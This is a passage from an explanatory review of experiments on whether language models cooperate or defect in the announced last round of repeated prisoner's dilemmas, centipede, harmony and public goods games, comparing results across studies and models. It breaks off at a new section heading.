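Dislike of unequal outcomes can have the same effect as reciprocity here. The utility function of Lu and colleagues includes a guilt penalty for every point by which a player is ahead. Defecting on a cooperator gains the player 2 points but puts them 5 points ahead, so a guilt weight above 2/5 makes the penalty larger than the gain. Chakraborty's efficiency-seeking player, who gets a bonus only when both players cooperate, also behaves like the reciprocator in the last round.

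Since both players move at once, a reciprocator has to act on what it expects its partner to do. It cooperates if it thinks the partner's chance of cooperating is at least 1/(*g* − 1), which is one half when *g* is 3. A selfish player's choice doesn't depend on this expectation.

Changing the size of the payoffs separates some of these motives. If all payoffs shrink, an altruist's thresholds don't change, because the partner's gains shrink along with the player's own costs. A fixed bonus for duty or mutual cooperation, however, matters more relative to the payoffs. Chakraborty used this in five-round games with 90 students. In one version, each round paid a quarter of the round before, so the fifth paid less than 0.4% of the first. Last-round cooperation was higher in that version than in one where payoffs declined more slowly. Chakraborty's statistical model classed 36–45% of the students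 as efficiency-seeking, 6–20% as altruistic, 1–4% as dutiful and the rest as selfish. A language model that imitates people like these should mostly be selfish or cooperate conditionally, and should almost never cooperate regardless of what its partner does.

Economists can fit such weights to a language model's choices too, but Lu and colleagues warn that the fitted weights summarize the model's behavior and do not recover its true preferences. A model that follows a fixed rule, "cooperate when possible", could be assigned a large guilt weight even if it makes no trade-offs.

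### A last round with two equilibria

If both players are reciprocators with *g* above 2, and both know this, mutual cooperation is an equilibrium of the last round, since neither gains by switching to defection. Mutual defection is also an equilibrium. Backward induction therefore fails at its first step, which requires defection to be the only equilibrium of the last round. The players can cooperate in round ten if both cooperated in round nine, and defect otherwise. A player who defects in round nine then gains 2 points, but loses 2 points in round ten and *g* for the betrayal. The same holds in every earlier round, so two rational players with full knowledge of each other can cooperate in all ten rounds.

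*Fairness in Repeated Games* similarly shows that players who want to help those who are kind to them and hurt those who are mean can cooperate in every round of a finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma when little is at stake in each round. Ordinarily, backward induction implies that if a single round has only one equilibrium, the finitely repeated game has only one subgame-perfect equilibrium, which repeats it. Oechssler (2011), in *Finitely repeated games with social preferences*, shows that this does not hold in general for players with social preferences.

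One reciprocator is not enough to sustain cooperation in round ten. If the partner's *g* is below 2, the partner defects, and a reciprocator who knows this defects too. *Patience or Fairness?* (Duffy and Munoz-Garcia, 2009) proves the corresponding result for players who dislike inequality: if at least one player cares too little about inequality, defection remains the only equilibrium of a single round.

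Selfish players may also imitate fair ones, much as they imitate tit-for-tat players in the model of Kreps and colleagues. *Cooperation and signaling with uncertain social preferences* describes an equilibrium in which the uninformed player cooperates in every round, including the last, when the selfish player who has been imitating a fair one defects. Cooperation in rounds one to nine is therefore very weak evidence of motive, in people or in models.

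### What the tests can separate

The predictions below assume the standard payoffs and, except in the last row, a partner who has cooperated so far. The right-hand column lists what each test leaves unresolved.

| Test | Prosocial disposition | Failed reasoning | Imitation | Cannot separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Announcing the last round | Cooperation continues | Cooperation continues | Cooperation falls toward human rates | Disposition from failed reasoning |
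| Neutral action names | Little change | Little change, or erratic play | Cooperation falls if the words prompted it | Any of the three, if nothing changes |
| A game where cooperation is dominant | Always cooperates | Sometimes defects | May copy the partner's moves, as in a dilemma | Any of the three, if the model always cooperates |
| Longer reasoning | Cooperation survives | More last-round defection | Depends on which texts the reasoning resembles | Failed reasoning from imitation, if defection rises |
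| Instruction to maximize own points | Cooperation may survive or yield | Little change | Play shifts toward that of people so instructed | Disposition from a different goal, if cooperation stops |
| Base against post-trained model | Cooperation rises with post-training | No clear prediction | Base model already shows the human pattern | Disposition from imitated demonstrations, if cooperation rises |
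| A partner who has defected | Altruist may cooperate, reciprocator defects | No clear prediction | Mostly defects | Reciprocity from imitation |

Announcing the last round removes the strategic motive for cooperating in it. *Revisiting strategic versus non strategic cooperation* tests this with people, who know in each round whether it is the last. The drop in cooperation in the last round measures the strategic part, and the cooperation that remains counts as non-strategic. A model, however, could also keep cooperating because it fails to notice what the last round implies.

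A model may recognize the game from the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 even when the names are neutral. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026), in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, change the prompt in steps. They remove a sentence that reveals the equilibrium, drop the name of the game, replace every payoff *x* with 2*x* + 1, and then rename the actions Circle and Square. The new payoffs leave an altruist's thresholds unchanged but double the penalty a reciprocator must feel for defecting, from 2 to 4. If cooperation disappears only at the last step, the action names were sustaining it, not the payoffs. That would count against a stable disposition, unless the model had lost track of which action helps the partner.

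De Melo and colleagues use the harmony game, in which cooperation is the dominant strategy, to check for surface pattern matching. Cooperating is best for both the player and the pair, so a model that defects has processed the payoffs incorrectly. Cooperation is weaker evidence that a model has processed them correctly, because a model that cooperates in every game would pass without using the payoffs.

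To test whether longer reasoning explains the cooperation, de Melo and colleagues recommend switching extended thinking on and off, or varying its length, in the same model. They also caution that a model's stated reasons may be rationalizations. If a model writes about fairness before cooperating, fairness may not have caused the choice.

Telling a model to maximize its points works best as a test in the last round, because in earlier rounds cooperating with a tit-for-tat partner may earn the most points. Even in the last round, defection can be ambiguous. Post-training also teaches models to follow instructions, so a model with a real disposition to cooperate might defect because it was told to maximize points. If the model still cooperates, a different goal becomes an unlikely explanation, but failed reasoning remains plausible.

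Training stages are hard to compare when copies of one model play each other, because replacing the base model with its post-trained successor changes the player, the partner and their shared history. Liu and colleagues therefore also give models from each stage the same records of past play and compare their next choices. A base model that cooperates about half the time may be answering at random.

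The kinds of prosocial motive are easiest to tell apart by how a player treats a partner who has defected. *Nicer Than Humans* (2024) uses opponents that move at random and raises their probability of cooperating in steps. A reciprocator should cooperate more as that probability rises, while a strongly dutiful player should cooperate at every level. A selfish player may also retaliate before the last round, so only a last-round choice isolates the motive.

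The partner's identity also matters. *Facing the Grim Truth* notes that it is hard to call a person's cooperation a mistake when beliefs, attitudes to risk, social preferences or cognitive limits could each explain it. The experiment removes several of these explanations by having people play a robot that they know follows grim trigger. Pal and colleagues tell their models only that the partner is "another agent", which leaves open whether anyone benefits from the points. A model that thinks its partner is a copy of itself may also have another reason to cooperate. If the prompt described the partner as a fixed program with no use for points, an altruist would have no reason left to cooperate in round ten, but a dutiful player would still have one.

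## What models do when the last round is announced

In experiments from June 2025 to October 2026, some models always cooperated in an announced last round, some never did, and some varied. These differences come partly from the models themselves and partly from which partners the experimenters chose and what they told the models about those partners in the prompts.

### Exactly ten rounds, or at least ten

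Pal and colleagues ran all 15 pairings of their five models, including each model with its own copy, under one prompt that gave "at least" ten rounds and another that announced exactly ten. Every model cooperated throughout under the first prompt. Under the second, the only change was that GPT-5 defected in round ten of every game it played, which accounted for six of the 30 last-round choices (two per pairing). It therefore beat each of the other models by 32 points to 27, while its two copies earned 28 each. The other four models earned 30 each when they played one another.

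GPT-5 clearly used the information about the end, while the other four models gave no sign of using it. In a separate experiment, Pal and colleagues told the models that the interaction would end after each round with a probability of 1%, 10%, 20% or 50%. A higher probability means fewer expected rounds in which cooperation can be rewarded, but Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 3.3 70B kept the same strategy at all four probabilities. Gemini 2.5 Pro cooperated less as the probability rose, so it did respond to the expected length of the game, even though it still cooperated in the tenth round when that round was announced as the last.

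These models' cooperation depends on what their partner does. Pal and colleagues asked each model 50 times what it would do after each possible result of the previous round, without saying how many rounds there would be. When the model had cooperated and its partner had defected, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o never cooperated in the next round, and Llama 3.3 70B did so 13 times in 50. In the ten-round games, nobody defected before round ten, so the last-round results only cover play after nine rounds of mutual cooperation. How the same models would treat a known defector in the last round remains untested in those games.

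After nine identical rounds, a model could also cooperate just by continuing the pattern, because the history in the prompt is an unbroken run of the letter L. Results for Llama 3.3 70B give some reason to worry about this. The model cooperated in every round in Pal and colleagues' experiments but only about 20% of the time in Affonso's, where it cooperated more often after its partner had defected (22%) than after its partner had cooperated (14%). Affonso used other games and partners, allowed more randomness in the answers, and shuffled the letters so that no letter always meant cooperation. Any of these changes could explain the difference, but a model with a stable preference for returning cooperation should show it in both experiments.

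### What lies behind Claude Opus 4.6's 57%

Affonso tested 25 models in two groups. Sixteen models, mostly cheaper ones, played each other, copies of themselves and scripted opponents, with five games for each combination. The other nine were frontier models, the most capable their companies offered, and included Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro. They played only scripted opponents, meeting each one once in each type of game. The prompt gave the total number of rounds and the current round number.

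Opus 4.6 cooperated in the last round of 41 of its 72 games, or 56.9%. Affonso contrasts this with the 0% that backward induction predicts. But the 72 games included prisoner's dilemmas, public goods games, in which players decide how much to pay into a shared pot, and a commons game, in which they harvest from a resource that collapses if they take too much. The opponents ranged from one that always cooperates to one that always defects. A player that reciprocates will cooperate only part of the time against this mix of opponents in any round, including the last.

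Affonso's own data allow a check on how much reciprocity could explain. Over rounds two to ten, Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8% of the time after its opponent had cooperated and 4.5% of the time after its opponent had defected. Suppose that these rates also held in round ten, and that a share *q* of the opponents had cooperated in round nine. Then

0.928*q* + 0.045(1 − *q*) = 0.569

which gives a *q* of about 0.59. If 59% of the opponents had just cooperated, the model's ordinary habits are enough to produce its last-round figure. Over the whole game, opponents had cooperated in 72% of the preceding rounds. The table repeats the calculation for other frontier models, with all figures in per cent.

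| Model | Round 1 | Round 9 | Round 10 | After opponent cooperated | After opponent defected | Share of cooperating opponents needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 | 55.6 | 56.9 | 92.8 | 4.5 | 59 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100 | 58.9 | 58.9 | 91.7 | 4.1 | 63 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100 | 64.8 | 56.3 | 90.4 | 4.1 | 60 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100 | 60.9 | 32.2 | 88.7 | 8.8 | 29 |
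| GPT-4.1 | 89.7 | 47.1 | 1.5 | 72.2 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.9 | 54.1 | 0 | 77.5 | 2.8 | No share fits |

Reciprocity could explain the last-round defections of three of the four Claude models if about 60% of their opponents had just defected. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 the required share is only half that, although it faced the same scripted opponents, so it probably did defect more because the game was ending. For GPT-4.1, reciprocity could explain round ten only if every opponent had just defected, and one of the opponents never defects. Gemini 3 Pro defected in all 61 of its last rounds, which its usual defection rates could not produce against any mix of opponents. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 3 Pro therefore treated the last round differently from earlier rounds, and GPT-4.1 did so without extended thinking.

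A share of 59% is plausible given the thirteen scripted opponents in Affonso's prisoner's dilemmas. An exact tit-for-tat player, which ignores the end of the game, would cooperate in round ten, the last round, with seven of them, assuming that the friendly scripts open with cooperation. These seven are always cooperate, tit-for-tat, a more forgiving tit-for-tat, grim trigger, and three others that cooperate as long as the player does. It would defect against always defect and against two scripts that open with a defection and draw it into a cycle of retaliation. One script chooses at random, and the result against the remaining two depends on their opening moves. Overall, the tit-for-tat player would cooperate in 58% to 73% of last rounds.

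The match is imperfect, though. The same player would cooperate in 88% of ninth rounds because of where the cycles of retaliation fall, but Opus 4.6 cooperated in only 56%, down from 72% in round seven. Retaliation may have built up during the game, or the model may have started defecting as the end approached. Only round-by-round results for each opponent could settle this. Affonso's paper does not include them, but it should be possible to calculate them from the public dataset.

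One result does point to cooperation in the last round. According to Affonso, the frontier Claude models cooperated in 100% of rounds of the standard dilemma, including round ten, when they played the opponent that always cooperates. Each model met each opponent once, so this result includes only one last-round choice per model.

The 57% figure depends on which opponents Opus 4.6 faced, so it should not be read as indecision about the last round. With only cooperative opponents, the figure would probably have been above 90%, and with only defectors it would have been close to zero. It also cannot be compared with human last-round rates, because the people in those experiments did not play against thirteen scripts.

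Among the cheaper models, GPT-5 Nano cooperated in at most 2.7% of choices in any round. GPT-4o Mini's cooperation fell steadily from the start, DeepSeek-R1's stayed roughly level, and Gemini 3 Flash's dropped sharply in the last round.

### Generous and extortionate partners

De Melo and colleagues controlled more of what their models encountered. Each scripted partner followed one of two strategies for twenty rounds. The generous strategy always rewarded cooperation and was lenient towards defection. The extortionate one cooperated just often enough to make cooperation worthwhile for the model, and exploited the model the rest of the time. Before the game, the prompt either described the partner as cooperative or competitive, based on a questionnaire, or gave no reputation. After each round, the model saw an uncaptioned picture of the partner's face.

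The partner's facial expression could depend on the result of the round. A "cooperative" partner looked happy after mutual cooperation and regretful after exploiting the model. A "competitive" partner looked happy after exploiting the model and regretful after mutual cooperation, as if it had missed a chance. A third kind of partner always looked neutral. Each of the newer models played ten games for every combination of three reputations, two strategies and three kinds of face, for a total of 180 games, 90 of them with a generous partner.

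Over whole games, the three models cooperated at similar rates. Claude Sonnet 4.6 cooperated in 57% of rounds, GPT-5.2 in 54% and Gemini 3 in 52%. These averages almost completely hide the difference between Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2 in the last round with a generous partner, because the round that best distinguishes between motives counts for only 5% of the average.

The models generally defected against extortionate partners in the last round. Altruism or duty strong enough to explain Claude Sonnet 4.6's cooperation with generous partners would have made it cooperate with extortionate ones too. It behaved like a reciprocator instead, which agrees with Affonso's figures for the same model.

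The model could also be following tit-for-tat as a rule, without wanting to be fair. It sometimes named tit-for-tat when explaining its choices. In the second round against one extortionate partner, it justified defecting partly on the grounds that this would give the partner an incentive to cooperate again. That reason doesn't apply in round twenty, the last round. If the model kept following the rule anyway, it would make the same choices as one that reciprocates out of fairness.

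The older models in the same study showed no comparable split. Claude 3.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o each played 702 games, and their last-round choices depended on much the same things as their earlier ones. They cooperated more with partners who were generous, had good reputations or showed cooperative faces. Claude 3.5 cooperated most in the last round and GPT-4o least. Only some of the newer models defected systematically in the last round. Affonso tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 and models as recent as GPT-5.4 in April 2026, and de Melo and colleagues reported their results that October, so neither study covers models released since then.

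### Two results for Gemini 3

In Affonso's study, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro never cooperated in the last round. In the study by de Melo and colleagues, Gemini 3 always cooperated in the last round with a generous partner who had a good reputation. When the partner's reputation was bad, Gemini 3 cooperated more if the partner had a cooperative face than a competitive one.

The partner's conduct can't be the whole explanation, because Gemini 3 Pro defected even on the opponent in Affonso's games that always cooperates. Gemini 3 also doesn't seem to have lost track of the rounds in the longer game. In the second round, it correctly wrote that there were "19 rounds remaining". It also cooperated more with partners of good reputation, which a model that had lost count would have no reason to do. In Affonso's games, the Gemini 3 models plainly responded to the final round, since they wrote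 about trust and reputation through round nine and then about strategy and defection in round ten.

The most likely cause is how each study described the partner to the model. Affonso's prompt called the partner "another player" and labeled the choices with two letters. De Melo and colleagues gave the partner a name, a character reference and a face, and presented the choice as being between two projects. Their experiment gives direct evidence that such details matter, because reputation changed Gemini 3's last choice while the partner's strategy stayed the same. Other differences may have contributed. The payoffs of 7, 5, 3 and 2 keep the gain from defecting at one or two points but make it a smaller share of the total. The game was twice as long, and the two studies may not have used the same version of Gemini 3.

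Gemini 2.0 Flash shows a similar gap. It cooperated in 8% of choices in Affonso's study, but in de Melo and colleagues' study its rate was between GPT-4o's 43% and Claude 3.5's 57%. The latter set-up seems to have made Google's models more cooperative, though half of the partners were generous, which alone would raise the rate. An easy way to test the set-up's effect would be to add only a single line about the partner's reputation to Affonso's prompt.

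Affonso classes Gemini 3 Pro as a "strategic exploiter" that builds trust in order to exploit it in the last round, but the later results cast doubt on that label as a general description of the model. Unlike a reciprocator, a selfish player would ignore the partner's reputation in the last round. Gemini 3 played like a selfish player when the prompt contained only letters and points, but much more like a reciprocator when the prompt described someone to reciprocate with.

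### One round, described in two ways

Models already differed in this way before the current generation. Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025), in *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, repeated an earlier human experiment with six models, using games of one, two and four announced rounds. The payoffs were 100, 65, 35 and 10, and the prompt told each model that it was an undergraduate in a research project. In other sessions, the prompt gave a probability that the game would continue after each round. One of those probabilities was zero, which makes the game identical to a one-round game. The table gives the percentage of cooperative choices, averaged over all rounds.

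| Player | One round | Two rounds | Four rounds | Continues with probability zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 10.3 | 10.1 | 21.4 | 9.2 |
| o1 | 0 | 3.1 | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0 | 0 | 1.6 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 12.5 | 25.0 | 21.1 | 3.1 |
| GPT-4o | 21.9 | 37.5 | 46.9 | 31.2 |
| Claude 3.5 | 37.5 | 25.0 | 30.5 | 100 |
| Claude 3.7 | 25.0 | 37.5 | 40.6 | 62.5 |

By mid-2025, reasoning models from different companies already differed in how much they cooperated. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 almost never cooperated, but Anthropic's Claude 3.7, which also used extended thinking, cooperated more than people did in every condition.

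The first and last columns matter most for explaining last-round cooperation, because both describe a single round. People treated the two descriptions alike. Claude 3.5 cooperated in 12 of 32 choices when the prompt announced one round, and in all 32 when it gave a zero probability of another. Claude 3.7 went from 8 to 20. Zheng and colleagues suggest that mentioning a possible future was enough to bring out cooperative habits. A stable disposition does not easily explain the difference, since the payoffs and the partner's prospects had not changed. The result fits better with a model that failed to infer from the zero probability that there would be no further round, or that responded to wording it associated with long-term relationships. The two models tested date from 2024 and early 2025, and nobody has shown that Claude Opus 4.6 or Sonnet 4.6 would make the same mistake.

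### Declines before the end

In some experiments cooperation faded over the whole game. In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025) had three copies of the same model play a public goods game with an announced length of ten rounds. They tested Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and Mistral Large. In each round a player either kept 10 points or put them into a pot, which the program multiplied by 1.1, 2 or 2.9 and divided equally among the three players. Contributing therefore left a player about 6.3, 3.3 or 0.3 points worse off than keeping the points, whatever the others did.

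Between 40% and 60% of players contributed at the start. The rate then fell, more steeply with Vietnamese prompts than with English ones, and by the last rounds all three players usually kept their points. Contributions were higher when the pot grew by more, so the models responded to how many points they would lose by contributing.

This decline is weak evidence of backward induction, although it resembles the late collapse that is missing from Pal and colleagues' ten-round dilemmas. Huynh and colleagues gave the players cooperative or selfish personalities, and models with selfish instructions contributed about 2% of the time or less. A conditional cooperator that keeps meeting free-riders will stop contributing even if the game has no known end. The decline also began in the early rounds, where a reaction to the other players' low contributions is a simpler explanation than the approach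 of round ten. The same paper's prisoner's dilemma results are difficult to use because it treats the payoffs as points to gain in one place and as penalties to avoid in another, which changes which option is defection.

A late decline in cooperation can also come from the program that runs the game. The fifteen-round dilemma in *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* does not test backward induction, because the prompts did not include the length of the game. The experiment also limited each answer to 1,024 tokens (word fragments). The original transcripts show that reasoning models sometimes reached this limit before giving a visible answer, and the program then recorded a defection.

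This happened in 1,498 of 1,920 choices by the model Kimi K2. Recorded cooperation fell to 76% towards the end of the game, but most of that decline came from invalid answers. Among valid answers, cooperation was 94.5% in the first two rounds and 89.5% in the last five.

Affonso avoided the second problem by excluding unreadable answers from the analysis. They made up less than 1% of the total, too few to explain why Gemini 3 Pro never cooperated in round ten.

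### Many matches in a row

Human players need practice before their cooperation unravels. A model that plays a single ten-round game gets no such practice, so the absence of unravelling in Pal and colleagues' experiments is not surprising by human standards.

*SODE* (Jung, Oh and colleagues, 2026) gave five small open models repeated practice. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B are ordinary chat models, while Qwen3 8B, Olmo 3 7B Think and a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 are reasoning models. Five copies of the same model formed a group, and every pair played a ten-round match in each episode. The prompt stated the exact number of rounds and told the model to maximize its total score. It also listed the moves from earlier episodes without names, so a model could learn how the others tended to play but could not recognize a former partner.

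Jung and colleagues recorded the round in which each player first defected. That round did not move steadily earlier, which it would have done if the models had learned backward induction as people seem to. The models often departed from the human sequence of cooperating for some time and then defecting for good. They switched back and forth, or defected early for no evident reason, much as human beginners do.

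Qwen3's written reasoning shows one way early defection came about. In a related thirty-round game with a scripted partner, the model let *p* stand for the chance that the partner would cooperate. It calculated an expected 3*p* points for cooperating and 4*p* + 1 for defecting, and defected because the second number is always larger. The arithmetic is correct for a single round but leaves out any effect of the choice on later rounds.

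Jung and colleagues then added a sentence to the prompt reminding the models that the best move in a single round may not produce the highest total. In the thirty-round game, the gap between Qwen3's cooperation rates with generous and extortionate partners grew from 53 to 80 percentage points, and in the ten-round matches Qwen3 defected later. Llama's play hardly changed. Backward induction already involves reasoning about later rounds, so the reminder should not have affected a model that was defecting because of it. Qwen3 was defecting because it considered only one round at a time, and Affonso interprets GPT-5 Nano the same way.

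The same study tested whether a minority of resilient cooperators can sustain cooperation among everyone else, as Mao and colleagues found in people. In some societies, two of the five copies were told to forgive, keep cooperating and not exploit the final rounds. Their presence raised cooperation among the uninstructed reasoning models by about 9 percentage points and delayed their first defection by 0.6 rounds. Most of this effect came from Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1, with almost no change in Olmo. Among the uninstructed chat models, cooperation fell by about 10 points, and Gemma's first defection came almost three rounds earlier. These models are small, and nobody has yet run a comparable series of matches with frontier models.

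### The centipede

The centipede game allows a similar test with players who take turns. Saponara, Abels and colleagues (2026), in *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment*, used a version with six decisions. The pot starts at 40 and grows by 40 each time a player passes. A player who takes ends the game and gets 75% of the pot, and the other player gets 25%. If nobody takes, the players split the pot equally in the "fair-end" version and get nothing in the "zero-end" version.

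At the sixth decision, the pot is 240 and the player can take 180. A selfish player takes, because an equal split would give them less. In the zero-end version, even an altruist should take, because passing leaves both players with nothing. So only the fair-end version has a last move that resembles cooperation in a known last round.

Saponara and colleagues asked eight models what they would do at each of the six decisions, with reasoning switched off. In the fair-end game, GPT-5.1 passed every time, including at the sixth decision, where passing lost it points it could not win back later. In the zero-end game, it became much more likely to take in the second half. GPT-5.4, released by the same company less than six months later, took from the third decision onwards. GPT-5.4 Nano, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 4 31B took at most decisions in both games. GPT-5.4 Mini and Llama 3.3 70B followed no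 simple pattern, and were less likely to take at the fourth decision than at those around it.

Backward induction recommends taking early, and three models took almost everywhere, but two of them, GPT-5.4 Nano and Qwen3.5 9B, had not understood the game. Both scored below 23% on a comprehension test also given to the human subjects, as did GPT-5.4 Mini. A player who simply prefers the larger share will also take at every opportunity, without reasoning backward from the last round. GPT-5.1 was one of five models that scored above 97%, so ignorance of the rules does not explain why it passed at the end.

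## Whether the models understand the game

GPT-5.1 passed a test on the rules of the centipede game and then gave up points at its last move. But a model can know the rules and still fail to see which choice earns more, and its cooperation in a last round would then be a mistake. Researchers have looked for such mistakes by changing the payoffs, the stated goal and how much the model reasons.

### A game where defecting never pays

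De Melo and colleagues used the same cover story about a green and a blue project in their harmony game but changed the payoffs. The table shows the model's own points in both games.

| | Partner chooses green | Partner chooses blue |
|---|---|---|
| Dilemma, model chooses green | 5 | 2 |
| Dilemma, model chooses blue | 7 | 3 |
| Harmony game, model chooses green | 8 | 7 |
| Harmony game, model chooses blue | 7 | 3 |

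Only the payoffs for green differ, but in the harmony game they make green, the cooperative choice, better whatever the partner does.

Claude 3.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o chose green only about 60% of the time. They mostly cooperated with generous partners and often defected against extortionate ones, much as in the dilemma. Claude 3.5 once defended choosing blue by saying it would "ensure I receive at least 7 points", although blue earns only 3 if the partner also chooses blue. All three models had scored 100% on quizzes about the dilemma's rules, so a perfect score does not guarantee that a model uses payoffs correctly.

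Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 chose green in every round of 18 games each. De Melo and colleagues then repeated the games with the models' reasoning effort at its lowest setting and found one exception. Claude Sonnet 4.6 switched to blue after its partner had chosen blue four times in a row, partly to signal that it was adapting. Although retaliation can be useful in a dilemma, it only lowered both players' scores in this game.

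These results make it unlikely that the three newer models misread the payoffs. The models are also unlikely to have just copied their partners, since half of the harmony games were against extortionate partners. They do not cooperate regardless of the game either, because they usually defected against the same extortionate partners in the dilemma.

With generous partners, Claude 3.5 cooperated in all 351 of its last rounds and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in all 90. Poor understanding of the payoffs could explain Claude 3.5's cooperation, but it is a much weaker explanation for Claude Sonnet 4.6's.

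The harmony game does not test whether a model recognizes the last round. Green is the right choice in every round, so a model that ignored the round number would still get a perfect score. Claude Sonnet 4.6 can compare two rows of payoffs, but it may not do so in round twenty of a friendly game.

The models' forecasts give some indication of what they considered at the end. Before each round, de Melo and colleagues asked how likely the partner was to choose green. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-5.2's average forecast for the last round was 0.88 when a generous partner had a good reputation and a cooperative face. It still defected in all ten of those games, as a selfish player would. Gemini 3's choices followed its forecasts more closely. When its average forecast was 0.25 it never cooperated, at 0.60 it cooperated twice in ten games, and at 0.89 or above it cooperated at least eight times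 in ten. A reciprocator's choice depends on its forecast in just this way. (These counts also show that Gemini 3 cooperated in 26 of 30 last rounds with generous partners of good reputation, slightly less than the "always" in the paper's summary.)

Failed reasoning remains a serious possibility for smaller open models. De Melo and colleagues tested six, including Gemma 4 31B and Llama 4 Scout, and none cooperated fully in the harmony game. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* reports similar evidence. When partners changed every round, people's cooperation fell from 56.1% to 28.5%, which makes sense because a new partner cannot return an earlier favor. The Qwen model cooperated in every round with both fixed and changing partners, and Gemma's rate fell only from 93% to 88%. Phi's rate rose from 28% to 50%, whereas a player who cooperates in the hope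 of a return would cooperate less.

### One sentence about the goal

Pal and colleagues added single sentences to their prompt to see how an explicit goal changes play, and again asked each model 50 times what it would do after each possible result. When told "Maximize your own number of points", Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro switched to defecting almost always. Llama 3.3 70B played grim trigger, and GPT-5 played a noisy version of win-stay, lose-shift, which repeats the last move after a good result and changes it after a bad one.

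This shows that the three models could easily be steered away from cooperation, but it is weaker evidence that they understood the game. The prompt described an interaction over "several rounds" with no known end. In such a game, constant defection is often a poor way to collect points. Against grim trigger, a constant defector has 7 points after three rounds, compared with 9 for a constant cooperator. Llama's answer arguably suited the instruction better than constant defection.

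The models may have responded more to the selfish tone of the sentence than to the goal. "Accumulate many points, but do not exploit" also made points the goal, yet it led Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o to cooperate unconditionally. "Exploit the other agent as much as possible" made all five models defect. "Play like a pro" had much less effect, although Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama became somewhat less forgiving. Obedience explains this pattern well, and to obey, the models only need to know which letter is the selfish choice.

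Pal and colleagues did not test these sentences together with an announced last round. That test would be more informative, because a model that understood both the goal and the game could cooperate for nine rounds and defect in the tenth.

The nearest available test is a single round with the same goal. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026), Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues told nine models to maximize their own points in one round of the dilemma and let them reason before answering. GPT-4o sometimes cooperated and sometimes defected. The other eight defected essentially every time: Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.5 27B. *CoopEval* (2026) had earlier reported the same result for modern models.

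In a single round, defecting is the correct answer to the instruction, so a model that defects shows both that it follows the instruction and that it can solve the game. The result for Gemini 3 Flash is particularly relevant because de Melo and colleagues used a preview version of the same model as their "Gemini 3". The model can evidently find the dominant action when the prompt makes its own points the goal. It also cooperated in most last rounds with generous partners of good reputation, and an inability to solve the single-round game is unlikely to explain that cooperation.

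### More reasoning and less cooperation

In 2025, there was a good case that models cooperated because they had not thought enough. People who decide faster in a public goods game tend to give more, though psychologists still dispute what this means. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) asked whether language models show the same pattern.

In their main game, GPT-4o played in a group of four, and each player started with 100 points. A player could keep the points or contribute them to a pot, which the program doubled and divided equally. Contributing left a player 50 points worse off than keeping the points, whatever the others did. GPT-4o contributed in 96% of trials when it answered directly. When it wrote out five or six steps of reasoning before answering, known as a chain of thought, its contribution rate fell by about 60%, and with fifteen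 steps it was 33%. Asking the model to reflect on its first answer and respond again also cut cooperation by more than half.

A single-round game resembles the last round of a longer game because no later round can reward cooperation or punish defection. But players in a last round have a shared history. A reciprocator that has just seen its partner cooperate nine times has good reason to expect a tenth, while in a single-round game it knows nothing about its partner. The same model could therefore defect in a single-round game and cooperate in a last round without making a mistake in either.

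Li and Shirado's prompt also left some doubt about whether the game was a single round, because it described everything else, including "future interaction", as uncertain. A model could have contributed in case it met the group again.

The content of the reasoning steps, and not just the length of the reasoning, may also have contributed to the drop from 96% to 33%. GPT-4o generated the steps itself, and in one five-step example the last step was to consider uncertainty and "ensure self-interest". The original prompt had not asked for self-interest. If steps like this were common, the reasoning may have given the model a selfish goal instead of helping it pursue one it already had.

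Li and Shirado also compared four pairs of models, with and without built-in reasoning, in 100 trials per game. The table shows how often they cooperated.

| Without reasoning / with reasoning | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods game |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o / o1 | 95 / 16 | 96 / 20 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash / Flash Thinking | 96 / 3 | 100 / 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 / DeepSeek-R1 | 3 / 0 | 23 / 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off / on | 100 / 96 | 99 / 93 |

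The first three rows compare different models, which may differ in more than reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is the only model Li and Shirado tested with reasoning both on and off. Its cooperation in the dilemma fell only from 100 to 96, compared with a gap of 79 points between GPT-4o and o1. DeepSeek-V3 almost never cooperated in the dilemma, even without built-in reasoning. So even in early 2025, reasoning did not reliably turn a cooperative model into a selfish one.

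In a ten-round version of the public goods game, groups of four GPT-4o models cooperated almost all the time, while groups of four o1 models did so about 20% of the time. The o1 models' choices were individually rational in each round, but their groups earned an average of 740 points over the whole game, compared with 3,932 for the GPT-4o groups. The models did not know how many rounds there would be, so the experiment did not test backward induction.

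Results from newer models make it harder to argue that models cooperate because they reason too little. De Melo and colleagues ran GPT-5.2 at its "xhigh" reasoning setting and Claude Sonnet 4.6 at "high" or "max". The two models made opposite choices in the last round with generous partners, so long reasoning is evidently compatible with both cooperation and defection. But De Melo and colleagues did not vary the reasoning effort in the dilemma itself, so Claude Sonnet 4.6 might play the last round differently with less reasoning.

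### Solving a game from its last move

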